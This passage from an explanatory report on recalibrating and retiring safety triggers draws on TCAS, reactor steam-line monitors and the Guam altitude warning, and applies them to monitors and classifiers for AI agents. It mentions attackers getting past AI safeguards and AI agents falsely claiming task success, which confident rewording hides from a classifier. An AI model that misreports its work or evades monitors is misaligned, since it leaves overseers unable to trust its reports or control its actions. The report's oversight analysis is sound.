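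At one real demand a year, collecting 299 would take three centuries, so nearly all the tests have to be artificial or come from other sites. The bound usually weakens here because the tests are not independent. Suppose a developer takes 30 known attacks on an AI agent and rewords each one ten times. If all ten versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the 300 tests count as only 30, and a miss rate of 9.5% remains possible. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, each group of ten counts as about 1.8 independent tests, by the formula for correlated monitors in the previous section. The 300 tests then count as about 55, and the upper limit on the miss rate is a little over 5%.

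Unrepresentative tests are worse, because adding more doesn't help. If a fifth of real demands are of a kind nobody thought to test, and the trigger misses half of those, it will miss at least 10% of all demands, even after a perfect score on 10,000 tests. A good test set also becomes unsuitable for the final test if engineers use it to choose the threshold. If they lower the threshold until the trigger catches every case in the set, a perfect score on that set is guaranteed and isn't evidence that the trigger will catch new cases, so the final test needs cases that weren't used for tuning.

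### Four sources of evidence

Replaying recorded data under the new setting is often the easiest way to get evidence. It is strong evidence about false alarms, since the recordings contain all the disturbances of ordinary operation. It is weaker evidence about demands, because the recordings contain few of them. Recordings also don't show what would have happened if the old trigger hadn't acted. If a monitor blocked an agent's third command, nobody knows what the fourth would have been, so a replay can't show whether a later check would have stopped the agent.

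Simulated demands can make up for the small number available in replay, and they can include dangers that have never happened. However, they test only what the designers thought of, and a simulator may leave out parts of the real system.

In parallel running, the new setting receives live data and engineers record what it would have done, while the old setting stays in control. Piedmont Airlines did something similar in 1982 with a prototype of TCAS, the aircraft collision warning system described below. According to a booklet from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the prototype recorded its advisories during about 900 hours of scheduled flights. The pilots could not see its displays, but industry observers flew along to assess it. A trial like this shows how often a trigger will fire in service, but 900 hours are far too few to show whether it fires when it is needed. If a dangerous encounter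 happened once in 100,000 flight hours, the trial would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

Parallel running is more informative when engineers only raise a threshold, because every extra miss must then come from the flags that the new setting drops, and reviewers can concentrate on those. In the example with a million sessions, raising the threshold from 50 to 70 drops 10,000 flags, ten of which are on dangerous sessions. Reviewers would find all ten by reading every dropped flag, but a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 74% of the time, so a clean sample would offer little reassurance.

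The last source is a sample of cases that score just below the current threshold. Nobody normally reviews these, so they can reveal misses that a log of activations omits. Cases near the threshold are more likely to be dangerous than cases far below it, so reviewers can find more misses in the same amount of time. But a dangerous request may score very low if the person has learned to disguise it, so the sample should also include some cases from across the range of lower scores.

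Any of these checks may show that no threshold is adequate, as Yan and colleagues found for the agent monitors they studied. They add that even if a monitor's scores separated true alarms from false ones more clearly, choosing a threshold that keeps the true alarms would require more manual review than a limited budget allows.

### Allowing for measurement error

A nuclear plant can't test its reactor on 299 real emergencies, so its engineers derive thresholds from physics. A safety analysis establishes the most extreme reading at which a trip can begin and still keep the reactor within its safety limit. This reading, called the analytical limit, allows for delays such as the time that the control rods take to fall. The engineers then subtract the measurement uncertainty, because an instrument that reads low would let the real value pass the analytical limit before the trip began:

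highest acceptable threshold = analytical limit − measurement uncertainty

Suppose the analytical limit for reactor power is 120% of the rated value. The instrument's calibration may be wrong by 6 percentage points, it may drift by 3 between calibrations, and the electronics may add an error of 2. Independent errors are unlikely to reach their worst values together in the same direction, so engineers usually combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

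√(6² + 3² + 2²) = 7

The threshold can be no higher than 113%. Engineers subtract in full any error that always pushes the reading in one direction, such as the effect of heat on a sensor, because such errors do not cancel out.

If normal fluctuations keep setting off the trip at 113%, the plant can justify a higher threshold by measuring power more accurately. An instrument calibrated to within 2 points lowers the total uncertainty to about 4.1 points, so the threshold can rise to almost 116% without reducing the safety margin. The plant's calibration records are the evidence. If they show that instruments have been drifting by 5 points rather than 3, the uncertainty with the old instrument is about 8 points, and even 113% is too high.

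The threshold also has to be outside the range of readings that healthy equipment produces, which the lowest permitted overspeed setting at Millstone was not. If no value satisfies both conditions, the plant needs a better measurement or different logic.

AI monitors have no analytical limit, because no physical law connects a score to harm. A developer can still measure the uncertainty in the scores. If the same dangerous session scores between 72 and 80 on repeated runs, a threshold of 75 will sometimes miss it, even if that threshold caught it in a single test.

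### How TCAS changed

Engineers gathered this kind of evidence for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) over many years, but still overlooked something. TCAS exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to each one by the closing speed. It can give a traffic advisory, which helps the pilot look for the other aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. A resolution advisory typically comes when 25 to 30 seconds remain.

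False alarms influenced the design of TCAS from the start. According to the FAA's booklet, collision warning systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but the agency and the airlines rejected them because they would have given too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports. After its trial with displays that pilots could not see, Piedmont flew an improved TCAS for about 1,200 hours in 1987, with advisories that pilots could see and follow. United and Northwest later flew pre-production units for over 4,000 hours combined.

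Version 6.02 of TCAS II, which US airlines had to install by the end of 1993, still produced many nuisance advisories, most of which would count as unneeded activations here. Version 6.04 reduced them, mainly by shrinking the protected space around each aircraft. *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7* (Chludzinski, 1999) describes the resulting loss of protection in simulated encounters between two aircraft, counting a near collision whenever they passed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Version 6.02 resolved every encounter that would have been a near collision without TCAS, but version 6.04 failed to resolve some of them. Version 6.04 also caused near collisions more often in 13 of the 20 classes of encounter and less often in none.

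Version 6.04a soon followed to correct a potential safety problem in both earlier versions. Version 7 was a much larger revision, with more than 300 changes. One change let TCAS reverse an advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend", when both aircraft had TCAS and the first advisory was making things worse. Another filtered out advisories when the aircraft would pass well to one side of each other, which would remove more false alarms.

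Lincoln Laboratory tested version 7 of TCAS on about two million encounters based on tracks recorded in US airspace. The simulators timed the aircraft's manoeuvres to create the worst cases and extended them slightly beyond what aircraft normally do. For each encounter, the researchers worked out what would have happened without TCAS, to separate the near collisions it caused from those it failed to prevent.

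An early release of version 7 sometimes reversed its advice several times in one encounter, and most of those encounters ended in a near collision. The designers then limited it to one reversal per encounter, but Lincoln Laboratory found that when both pilots obeyed, results were still worse with reversals than without them. The assessment team kept reversals anyway, partly because a separate safety study had been satisfactory and partly because it saw no overwhelming evidence for removing them. Since reversals were the new feature, the team should instead have required evidence for keeping them. Further analysis showed that encounters with a reversal overwhelmingly tended to lose separation, and the designers changed the logic again, after which performance improved dramatically.

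The table shows how often TCAS caused a near collision in three classes of encounter when both pilots followed its advice. Version 7 has two columns because it can use altitude readings in steps of 100 or 25 feet.

| Encounter class | 6.02 | 6.04 | 6.04a | 7 (100 ft) | 7 (25 ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, aircraft planned to cross in altitude | 0.38% | 2.03% | 1.65% | 0.78% | 0.57% |
| 15, no planned crossing | 0% | 0.97% | 0.73% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
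| 19, no planned crossing | 2.46% | 2.91% | 0.49% | 0.18% | 0.04% |

Across all classes, version 7 had fewer near collisions than any earlier version, including 6.02. In class 8, however, it still caused more near collisions than the original did. The overall trade was probably good, because most real encounters in the United States involve no planned crossing, but a team that looked only at the total would have missed the increase in class 8.

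Chludzinski also replayed old failures. In tests of version 6.04a, 639 encounters had ended in a near collision even though both pilots responded properly. The researchers sorted these into 30 groups and chose one encounter to represent each. Version 7 resolved 28 of the 30 with the 100-foot readings and 27 with the 25-foot readings. One of the remaining failures, in which an aircraft suddenly climbs steeply 20 seconds before the closest approach, had been a problem for TCAS since version 6.04 reduced the protected space. Because the 639 failures came from about 30 patterns, they provide far fewer than 639 independent tests. Chludzinski also notes that success with one encounter does not guarantee success with the rest of its group.

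Even two million encounters left gaps. The simulations did not include horizontal positions or more than two aircraft, so Lincoln Laboratory could not evaluate the new sideways filter or the logic for several aircraft. Manufacturers then tested complete units for certification and found three potential safety problems:

- When another aircraft appeared suddenly, TCAS could give its advisory later than earlier versions had, or not at all.
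- A faulty data link between two aircraft could keep TCAS from responding properly.
- With several aircraft nearby, TCAS could fail to strengthen its advice when one of them turned towards it.

The FAA's certification office refused to approve the units until the designers solved these problems. The first set of corrections caused near collisions in kinds of encounter that previously had none, so European researchers modified one correction and the laboratories ran the encounters again. The final version did at least as well as the previous one. Every correction needed the full set of tests, because a change that helped in one kind of encounter could do harm in another.

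Monitoring in service revealed a problem that could not appear in simulations where pilots always follow advisories correctly. A bulletin published by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, reports as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots responded wrongly to the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". TCAS II Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off" and also changed the logic for reversals. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* tested the new version on more than eight million encounters. *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* found that staying on the old version was riskier than upgrading. This comparison is useful for any recalibration, because the old setting also has a miss rate.

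The collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 drew scrutiny to a limit on TCAS alerts. TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground when an aircraft is climbing, or below 900 feet when it is descending. A presentation by the NTSB (2026) describes these heights as a tradeoff to minimise nuisance alerts. The airliner was below them, so its crew received only a traffic advisory, about 20 seconds before the collision. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed.

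The investigators also simulated the accident with a system that uses the positions that aircraft broadcast. The NTSB found that the airliner's crew would have received two alerts with this system, the first 59 seconds before the collision. This is good evidence that the newer system could have warned the crew much earlier, but it doesn't show how often the system would sound during ordinary approaches to a busy airport. FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts* reports that the NTSB has recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits for future systems. An evaluation is the right first step because one collision proves that the old limit can cause a missed alert, but not that a lower limit would be better overall.

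### Anthropic's biology classifier

Public accounts of recalibrated AI monitors contain much less evidence than the TCAS reports. Anthropic released its language model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because it thought misuse of the model, such as developing a biological weapon, could be catastrophic.

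This is the cost rule applied to an extreme case. A very large L justifies blocking requests that are almost certainly harmless, and falling back to a weaker model lowers c because the user still gets an answer. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI uses a similar fallback for requests that its classifiers flag as risky cybersecurity work. False alarms still inconvenience users, especially specialists who need the stronger model.

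Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a request is sent to the weaker model, by about 85% in testing. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should notice the difference most. Professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design remains blocked.

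Anthropic does not give the biology fallback rates before and after the 85% reduction. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats the company's launch figure that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions, but this combined cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If biology accounted for all of them, the reduction would bring the figure below about 0.75% of sessions. The true biology rates before and after were presumably lower.

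The larger gap is the lack of data on misses. Anthropic would also have measured an 85% reduction if it had switched the classifier off for 85% of the requests it used to block. The company writes that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, without giving a miss rate or the number of tests. It may have good reasons to keep details of its tests from attackers, but a miss rate and a sample size would reveal little to them and would let outsiders judge whether the change was safe.

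The evidence for an earlier change to the same model's cybersecurity classifier has the opposite gap. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It does not report how much more often. The 99% figure also covers only this technique, and variations on it are not independent tests of whether the classifier can stop others.

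### Why evidence expires

The Amazon report reached the US government within three days of Fable 5's release. Any tests Anthropic ran before the launch had not covered this technique, and the company had to accept more false alarms to reduce misses before it had finished reducing existing ones. Anthropic may face the same trade-off with a separate set of classifiers, which restrict using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company refined these classifiers "to respond to new threats".

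Attackers do not choose their requests at random, which undermines the zero-miss bound. Suppose 299 tests have shown that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks. If an attacker can try 100 independent variations, and each has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker can then reuse the one that worked. Evidence that a monitor can stop attackers has to come from testers who can also adapt, and it should include how many attempts they needed to get through.

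Harmless users change their behaviour too. Programmers who find that a certain word triggers a block will avoid that word, and false alarms will fall even though the monitor has not improved. If the company then loosens the rule because it rarely fires, it may be relying on data that no longer represent what people want to do.

Updating the monitored model can have the same effect even if the users stay the same. When Advani trained the false-success classifier on runs by models from 2024 and tested it on newer ones, it ranked a random false success above a random real one only 73% of the time, down from about 83%. It did even worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, at 67% to 69% for the simpler versions of the classifier. The agents were still making false claims of success, but in different words. In a preliminary test, rewriting an honest admission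 of failure in a confident style reversed the classification in roughly 20–25% of cases.

Restoring a classifier's performance in a new setting may not take much data. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, one version of Advani's classifier recovered to between 79% and 83%. A developer can therefore keep a small budget for labelling and use it whenever the agent's model, instructions, tools or mix of tasks changes. The approval for a new threshold should list the versions on which engineers tested it. If any of them changes, the approval should lapse until someone repeats the tests.

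The same problem develops more slowly in physical triggers, as instruments age, plants raise their rated power, and airlines fly new routes. The FAA planned to use data on TCAS versions 6.04a and 7 as a baseline for judging version 7.1 in service. Physical processes do not adapt to evade sensors, however, so a plant can rely on old tests as long as its equipment and operating conditions stay within the limits those tests assumed.

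## Evidence for retiring a trigger

Anyone who proposes to retire a trigger has to show that the hazard has gone or that something else will stop it. A case for removal should answer six questions:

1. Which hazard did the designers install the trigger for?
2. Does the safety analysis, the study showing that the plant can withstand certain accidents, rely on it?
3. What else would catch the hazard?
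4. Are those other defences independent, or could one fault disable several of them?
5. What do the false alarms cost?
6. Could staff restore the trigger if the decision turned out to be wrong?

Discussion usually starts with the fifth question, and an alarm log can answer much of it. The first question can take more work because triggers stay in use after the people who asked for them have left, and engineers may since have connected other equipment to the same signal.

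### "It has never been needed"

People who want to remove a trigger often argue that it has never met a real demand. By the Poisson formula used earlier for spurious trips, the chance of seeing no demands in T years, at a rate of d a year, is e^(−dT). This chance falls to 5% when

d = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

A quiet record of T years therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only demand rates higher than 3/T.

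| Record with no demands | Highest demand rate it leaves open | Chance of at least one demand in the next 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.15 a year, or one every 7 years | 95% |
| 200 reactor-years | 0.015 a year, or one every 67 years | 26% |
| 2,000 reactor-years | 0.0015 a year, or one every 667 years | 3% |

A plant can go twenty years without a demand on the trigger even if the demand rate is high enough to make one almost certain in the next twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but the plant's own record isn't enough to establish that.

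Pooling the records of 100 similar plants gives a much tighter bound, provided the hazard arises at about the same rate in all of them. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 reactor-years come from plants that lack an interlock that prevents the hazard at the others. These plants need the trigger most, but their own record is consistent with a rate as high as 0.03 a year, 20 times the pooled bound.

Years without a recorded demand also count only if somebody would have noticed one. If a second trigger usually acts first, every demand may be logged under that trigger. Years when the trigger was bypassed don't count unless another instrument was recording the hazard.

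Engineers should choose which plants to pool before they look at the results. With one demand in 2,000 reactor-years, the upper bound is about 0.0024 a year. Leaving out the plant that had the demand, on the grounds that it was unusual, would lower the bound to about 0.0015. Pooling also lowers the bound only for each plant, not for the industry as a whole. A regulator overseeing 100 plants, each with a rate of 0.0015 a year, should still expect a demand about every seven years.

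Even a well-supported low rate may not justify removal if the hazard is severe. Let s be the number of false alarms a year, c the cost of each, u the chance that every other defence misses a demand, and L the loss if that happens. Removal is worthwhile if

sc > duL

Suppose a trigger causes one needless shutdown every five years, costing $2 million each time, or $400,000 a year on average. If an accident would cost $10 billion and nothing else would stop it, a demand rate of 0.0015 a year gives an expected loss of $15 million a year, nearly 40 times as much. At that rate, removal is justified only if the other defences fail in fewer than about one demand in 37. If the plant has only its own 20 years of records, they must fail in fewer than about one in 3,750. A case for removal therefore depends heavily on evidence about the other defences, however long the trigger has been quiet.

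### The steam line radiation monitors

In a boiling water reactor, steam flows directly from the core to the turbine, so radioactive gas from badly damaged fuel would enter the main steam lines. US plants had gamma-ray detectors beside these lines to give early warning. A moderately high reading sounded an alarm, and a higher one shut down the reactor and closed the main steam isolation valves, which cut the reactor off from the turbine.

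In September 1992, the Perry plant in Ohio applied to remove both automatic actions. Making the plant's case in *Operating License Amendment Request*, Lyster (1992) writes that spurious trips and isolations across the industry had prompted an owners' group to ask whether plants could do without these signals. Lyster does not report how many false alarms had occurred, so the application gives a reason for removal but does not measure how much disruption they caused.

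In July 1987 the group and General Electric, the reactors' designer, sent the NRC a general study, NEDO-31400. They asked for acceptance by 1 December, according to the NRC's catalogue. The NRC accepted the study on 15 May 1991, after many meetings and clarifications.

The group first checked which of the two actions the plants' safety analyses relied on. No participating plant relied on the monitors to shut down the reactor. Most relied on them to close the valves, but only in a control rod drop accident. In this accident, a rod sticks in the core, separates from its drive and later falls out, causing a burst of power that may damage fuel. Perry's analysis assumes that a different trigger, which responds to high neutron flux, shuts down the reactor.

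The shutdown function was therefore fairly easy to give up, but removing the valve closure required a new analysis. General Electric compared what would happen to the radioactive gas with the valves closed and open.

| | Valves close | Valves stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Noble gases such as xenon and krypton | All reach the condenser, the vessel that turns used steam back into water | All reach the condenser |
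| Treatment | The offgas system, which treats gas from the condenser, stops | The offgas system keeps running |
| Release | The condenser leaks 1% of its contents a day, unfiltered | The gases decay in the offgas system before release |
| Iodine | A tenth reaches the condenser, and a tenth of that stays airborne and can leak | The offgas system retains whatever arrives |

The analysis assumes that the gas reaches the condenser instantly, before the valves can close. Closing them would then stop the equipment that could have treated the gas. Perry's offgas system is designed to hold krypton for 59.3 hours and xenon for 54.2 days. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so less than a thousandth of it would remain by the time it left the system. On these assumptions, the trigger's action would do more harm than good even when the alarm was true.

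General Electric calculated a whole-body dose of 0.01 rem with the valves open. Perry calculated 0.003 rem at the edge of the area it controls, compared with an NRC guideline of 6 rem. Perry assumed less dispersion of the gas in the air than General Electric did, which by itself would raise the dose by 43%, but its result was lower because its offgas system holds the gas longer.

These figures do not cover an accident at low power, when the offgas system may not be running. General Electric and the NRC concluded that the consequences would then resemble those with the valves closed, which were already acceptable. But a mechanical vacuum pump can also draw gas from the condenser, and the monitors isolated its line when they detected high radiation. General Electric's study had not justified removing this automatic isolation, so Perry kept it.

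Perry had another defence against the accident itself. Below 20% power, a two-channel control system restricts which rods operators can move, so that no single rod could cause serious damage if it dropped. If the system is out of service at that power level, operators may move rods only to shut the reactor down. The limit for a dropped rod was 280 calories of heat per gram of fuel, and NRC staff expected 75 to 135 at Perry. Lyster argues that any release would be too small to set off the radiation monitors.

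The dose calculation nevertheless assumed that this control system did not exist. This answers the fourth question well, because the result holds even if the best of the other defences fails completely.

### What the regulator wanted in return

The NRC attached three conditions to its acceptance. Each plant had to show that General Electric's assumptions covered its reactor. It also needed procedures for dealing quickly with raised radioactivity in the steam lines. Finally, it had to set the alarms on its steam line and offgas monitors at 1.5 times the normal background from nitrogen-16, a short-lived isotope that forms in water passing through the core. If either alarm sounded, the plant had to sample the coolant promptly.

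Perry checked its stock of radioactive material against the 18 values in the general study. Two of its values, for krypton-89 and xenon-133m, were higher, but Perry and General Electric concluded that lower values for other isotopes more than made up for the difference.

To meet the other conditions, Perry planned to lower its steam line alarm from 2.0 to 1.5 times background and change the instructions for responding to it. The lower threshold would warn operators earlier than before, but they would have to decide what to do. It might also produce more false alarms, but each would require a coolant sample instead of a shutdown.

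Perry asked for an exception for its offgas monitor because the monitor sits where nitrogen-16 has already decayed, which makes a multiple of the nitrogen-16 background a poor threshold. The general study assumed that an alarm would sound at a release of between 1 and 10 curies a second. Perry's existing alarms were set far lower, and one typically sounded at 0.01 curies a second above background. The monitor had also detected real faults. Its readings rose during each of the first two fuel cycles, and tests during the shutdowns that followed found two leaking fuel rods after the first cycle and a leak in one fuel bundle after the second. Few proposals to remove a trigger can include evidence that a remaining defence has already caught milder versions of the hazard.

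General Electric's study also compared the risks of keeping and removing the trip. Removal slightly increased the chance that the reactor would fail to shut down when necessary, but it prevented needless shutdowns, each of which has a small chance of starting an accident. The study found a net improvement in safety. Lyster does not give the numbers, and both the designer and the plants wanted this result. The dose calculation is more persuasive, because the true dose would reach the NRC's guideline only if General Electric's figure were too low by a factor of 600.

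Other plants did the same. The NRC's *Application for amend to License NPF-57* (1992) records a February request to remove the same functions, and the NRC's *Application for amend to License NPF-21* gives the purpose as reducing unnecessary shutdowns. *Amends 176 & 207 to licenses DPR-71 & DPR-62*, a library record of two licence changes, confirms that removal went ahead elsewhere.

### When no safety analysis relies on the trigger

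A more recent request shows how much a short answer to the second question can leave out. In July 2025 Constellation asked to remove another automatic trigger for steam line isolation at the second reactor of its Nine Mile Point plant in New York. Sensors there close the valves when the area around the steam lines gets too hot, which may mean steam is leaking. Constellation proposed to keep limits on the temperature but have operators respond by hand. The NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Unit 2* (2025) includes the company's main arguments.

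Constellation states that no analysis supporting its licence relies on this automatic closure. This supports retiring the trigger, but safety analyses usually concentrate on the worst accidents, and a trigger may still be useful in smaller ones. The company still has to show how quickly operators would notice a leak and close the valves, and what would happen if they were busy with something else.

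The company also had to explain why the change would not create a new kind of accident or significantly reduce the safety margin. Both printed answers are about longer intervals between tests, which is a different change. In one, the company also states that no installed equipment would operate differently, although the valves would no longer close by themselves. NRC staff still proposed to find that the request met all three required standards. The full application may contain better reasoning, but these two answers don't support removing the trigger.

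The NRC described a review of 31 reports from January 1984 to November 1985 in which a temperature monitor had isolated equipment at a boiling water reactor. Only one of the trips was valid. A precision of about 3% is a strong reason to correct the trigger, but the one valid trip shows that such triggers can detect a real condition.

### Guam

The FAA left no record of having considered these questions when it disabled the minimum safe altitude warning at Guam. The warning is a program in the computers that process radar data. It alerts an air traffic controller when an aircraft is dangerously low, and the controller can then warn the pilots by radio. At Guam it produced many nuisance alerts.

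According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared new software settings in March 1993 that confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covers less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and none of it is near the airport. The settings took effect in February 1995.

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 was approaching Guam at night. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the landing system gave the crew only sideways guidance. The aircraft hit high ground at Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport. The NTSB's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468* (2000) reports that the crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The warning program gave no alert because the aircraft was inside the area where the program had been disabled.

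The NTSB placed much of the blame on the crew. The first officer and flight engineer had not properly checked how the captain was flying the approach, the captain was tired, and the airline had not trained its crews well enough. The NTSB also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by deliberately disabling the warning and managing the system poorly.

The table compares the two cases.

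| Question | Steam line monitors | Guam altitude warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Serious fuel damage, especially after a dropped control rod | An aircraft flying into the ground |
| Reliance | Checked plant by plant; most relied on the valve closure, so General Electric analysed its removal | No recorded check |
| Other defences | High-power trip, rod controls, offgas treatment and alarms | Mainly the crew and their instruments; no recorded assessment |
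| Independence | Doses calculated as if Perry's rod controls did not exist | No recorded assessment |
| Cost of false alarms | Needless shutdowns, not counted in Perry's application | "Numerous" nuisance alerts |
| Restoring it | Detectors and alarm stay in place | Possible by changing software, but nobody had set a date |

The most serious omission was probably the ground warning's independence from the crew. If a crew loses track of its height, the remaining defences in the cockpit depend largely on the same few people, and fatigue or poor training can weaken all of those defences. The ground warning did not require the crew to notice anything, but a controller had to pass on the alert in time, so it might not have saved the flight.

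The people involved had reportedly agreed to disable the warning only until they found a better solution, but no document records the agreement. In July 1995, evaluators noted that the warning was disabled and wrote that pilots had received a notice, but investigators could not find the notice. In February 1996, staff prepared new software with the warning still disabled. The supposedly temporary bypass had in effect retired the warning, which had been disabled for two and a half years by the time of the crash.

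Recalibrating the warning was a better solution. The FAA restored it on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the crash, by adjusting its settings to reduce the false alarms. The warning still produced about 18 nuisance alerts a day, and work on them continued. The crash had made the task a higher priority, but the speed of the repair suggests that recalibration had been practical before the crash.

At 18 a day, the retuned warning would have given about 16,000 nuisance alerts between February 1995 and the crash, which is a real burden. But if the warning had only a one in ten chance of saving the Korean Air flight, keeping it would have saved about 23 lives on average, or one for roughly every 700 nuisance alerts. The staff at Guam could not have known that such a crash was coming, but they knew the warning existed to prevent accidents of that kind.

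The FAA then looked for similar problems by re-certifying the warning at all 193 sites that had it, and found that settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, did not match a newly installed radar. Test flights at 23 sites revealed a previously unknown area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was disabled. Inspections of new radars had not required a check of the warning. An organisation that relies on a second defence to justify retiring the first should test that the second is switched on.

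### Replacing an AI monitor

Companies that run AI agents may have to decide whether to retire an old monitor whenever they buy or build a better one. Keeping both uses more computing time and produces extra false alarms. But higher recall alone doesn't justify retiring the old monitor, because the new one may catch more cases overall and still miss some that the old one caught.

The first question is often hard to answer for an AI monitor because its purpose changes. Staff may have added rules after incidents, and the new monitor's designers may not know about them. The company should list every kind of case the old monitor has correctly flagged. It should also check its risk assessments and promises to customers, which serve much the same purpose as a plant's safety analysis.

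A unique-catch test helps answer the third question. The company runs both monitors, at their in-service thresholds, on cases already known to be dangerous and counts the cases that only the old monitor catches. This invented example uses 200 cases.

| | New monitor caught | New monitor missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor caught | 160 | 0 |
| Old monitor missed | 26 | 14 |

The old monitor caught 80% of the cases and the new one caught 93%. The old one caught no cases that the new one missed, but such cases could still exist. The calculation for zero misses in the previous section applies here too, and it shows with 95% confidence that only the old monitor would catch less than 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%, of dangerous cases.

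Whether that is low enough depends on the costs. In the earlier example, 100 of a million sessions are dangerous, a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $50. If the old monitor raises 1,000 false flags that the new one doesn't, retiring it saves $50,000 per million sessions. But at the upper limit of 1.5%, retirement would also add 1.5 misses, costing $150,000. To be 95% confident that retirement saves money, the company has to show that unique catches make up less than 0.5% of dangerous cases. That takes 598 independent dangerous cases with no unique catches.

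If the old monitor had been the only one to catch two of the 200 cases, the best estimate of the share that only it catches would be 1%, and the company could expect to lose money by retiring it. The company could retrain the new monitor to catch those two cases, then repeat the test on fresh ones. It could also turn the part of the old monitor that caught the two cases into a simple rule and retire the rest.

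The source of the cases matters as much as their number. If most came from the old monitor's alerts, the sample will overstate how many cases only the old monitor catches and understate how many only the new one catches. Cases from the new monitor's training data will make it look better than it is. Incident reports, customer complaints and attacks by independent testers are better sources.

The test also assumes that the new monitor is always running. If it is down 0.5% of the time and agents keep working, the old monitor would catch 80% of the dangerous sessions in those periods. That adds unique catches equal to 0.4% of all dangerous sessions, which is most of the 0.5% that the company can accept. Pausing the agents whenever the new monitor is down would prevent this.

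The old and new monitors may also fail together. If both read the same log and an agent can alter it, having two monitors is little better than having one, and the company needs to answer the fourth question whether or not it retires the old monitor. Finally, a company can restore its old monitor only while it still has the model, instructions and threshold. If a supplier runs the model and plans to withdraw it, the company should find out the withdrawal date before deciding, because it can't reverse the retirement after that date.

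## Making the change and checking the result

People can still make mistakes when they carry out a well-supported decision. Staff may enter the new threshold on the wrong channel, the night shift may not hear about it, or nobody may check whether the false alarms stopped. These steps guard against such mistakes:

1. One named person, the owner, writes down the change, the evidence for it and the expected result.
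2. Someone who does not bear the cost of the false alarms approves it.
3. Engineers test the changed trigger before anyone relies on it.
4. The owner writes down a rollback condition, meaning a result that will make staff restore the old setting.
5. Operators on every shift learn what the trigger will do differently and confirm that they have understood.
6. Staff introduce the change in stages.
7. On a date chosen in advance, the owner compares the result with the forecast, then closes the change, extends the trial or rolls it back.

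Engineers have to test the installed trigger because staff can install a correct design wrongly. At Millstone, the wrong bearing arrived under the correct part number. Where possible, engineers should feed a known input to the sensor and follow the signal all the way to the action, because a test that starts halfway along won't find a fault in the first half.

If the change replaces an automatic action with an alarm, the operator becomes part of the trigger, and the test has to include the operator. The condition for a safe delay then becomes

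time to notice + time to decide + time for the action to work < time from detection to harm

An operator who needs one minute to notice an alarm and three minutes to diagnose it can't replace a trigger for a hazard that causes damage in two minutes.

### Who should approve the change

The people who deal with false alarms know the most about them, but they have a reason to set the threshold too high. In the earlier cost example, a monitor's best threshold was 50 if a miss cost $100,000. Suppose the manager whose staff review the flags pays for every review but only $10,000 of each miss, and customers bear the rest. The best threshold for the manager's budget is then 70.

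Per million sessions, moving from 50 to 70 saves the manager about $500,000 in needless reviews and adds ten misses, which cost the manager $100,000. The manager is $400,000 better off. But the ten misses cost $1 million in total, so the company and its customers together are $500,000 worse off.

A safety department that answers for misses but doesn't pay for reviews has the opposite bias. It may choose a threshold of 30, which produces 62,500 flags instead of 12,500. Neither side should decide alone. The NRC's guidelines for restarting a reactor after a trip are a good model because they require two people to agree and send the decision to a committee if either refuses. The people who deal with the false alarms should supply the evidence and have a say, but someone else should also have to approve the change.

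### Stages and rollback

A company might apply a new AI monitor setting to 1% of sessions, then 10%, then all of them. In the same example, 1% of a million sessions contains only one dangerous session on average. The 1% stage can quickly reveal a crash or a large number of false flags, but it gives almost no evidence about misses.

A reactor's separate channels also let engineers make a change in stages. Suppose a plant has justified raising a high-power trip from 109% to 111%, and any two of its four channels can trip the reactor. Engineers could change two channels first and watch how they behave. In a real surge, the two unchanged channels would still trip the reactor at 109% if both worked. If one of them failed, the reactor might not trip until 111%, so the higher setting has to be safe before the trial begins.

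The rollback condition should depend on something staff will see soon, because waiting for a real miss is too dangerous and could take years. For an AI monitor, the owner might write: "Restore the old setting if the new one misses any test case the old one catches, or raises more than 460 false flags in a week." If the company expects 400 independent false flags a week, chance alone would push the count above 460 in fewer than one week in 500.

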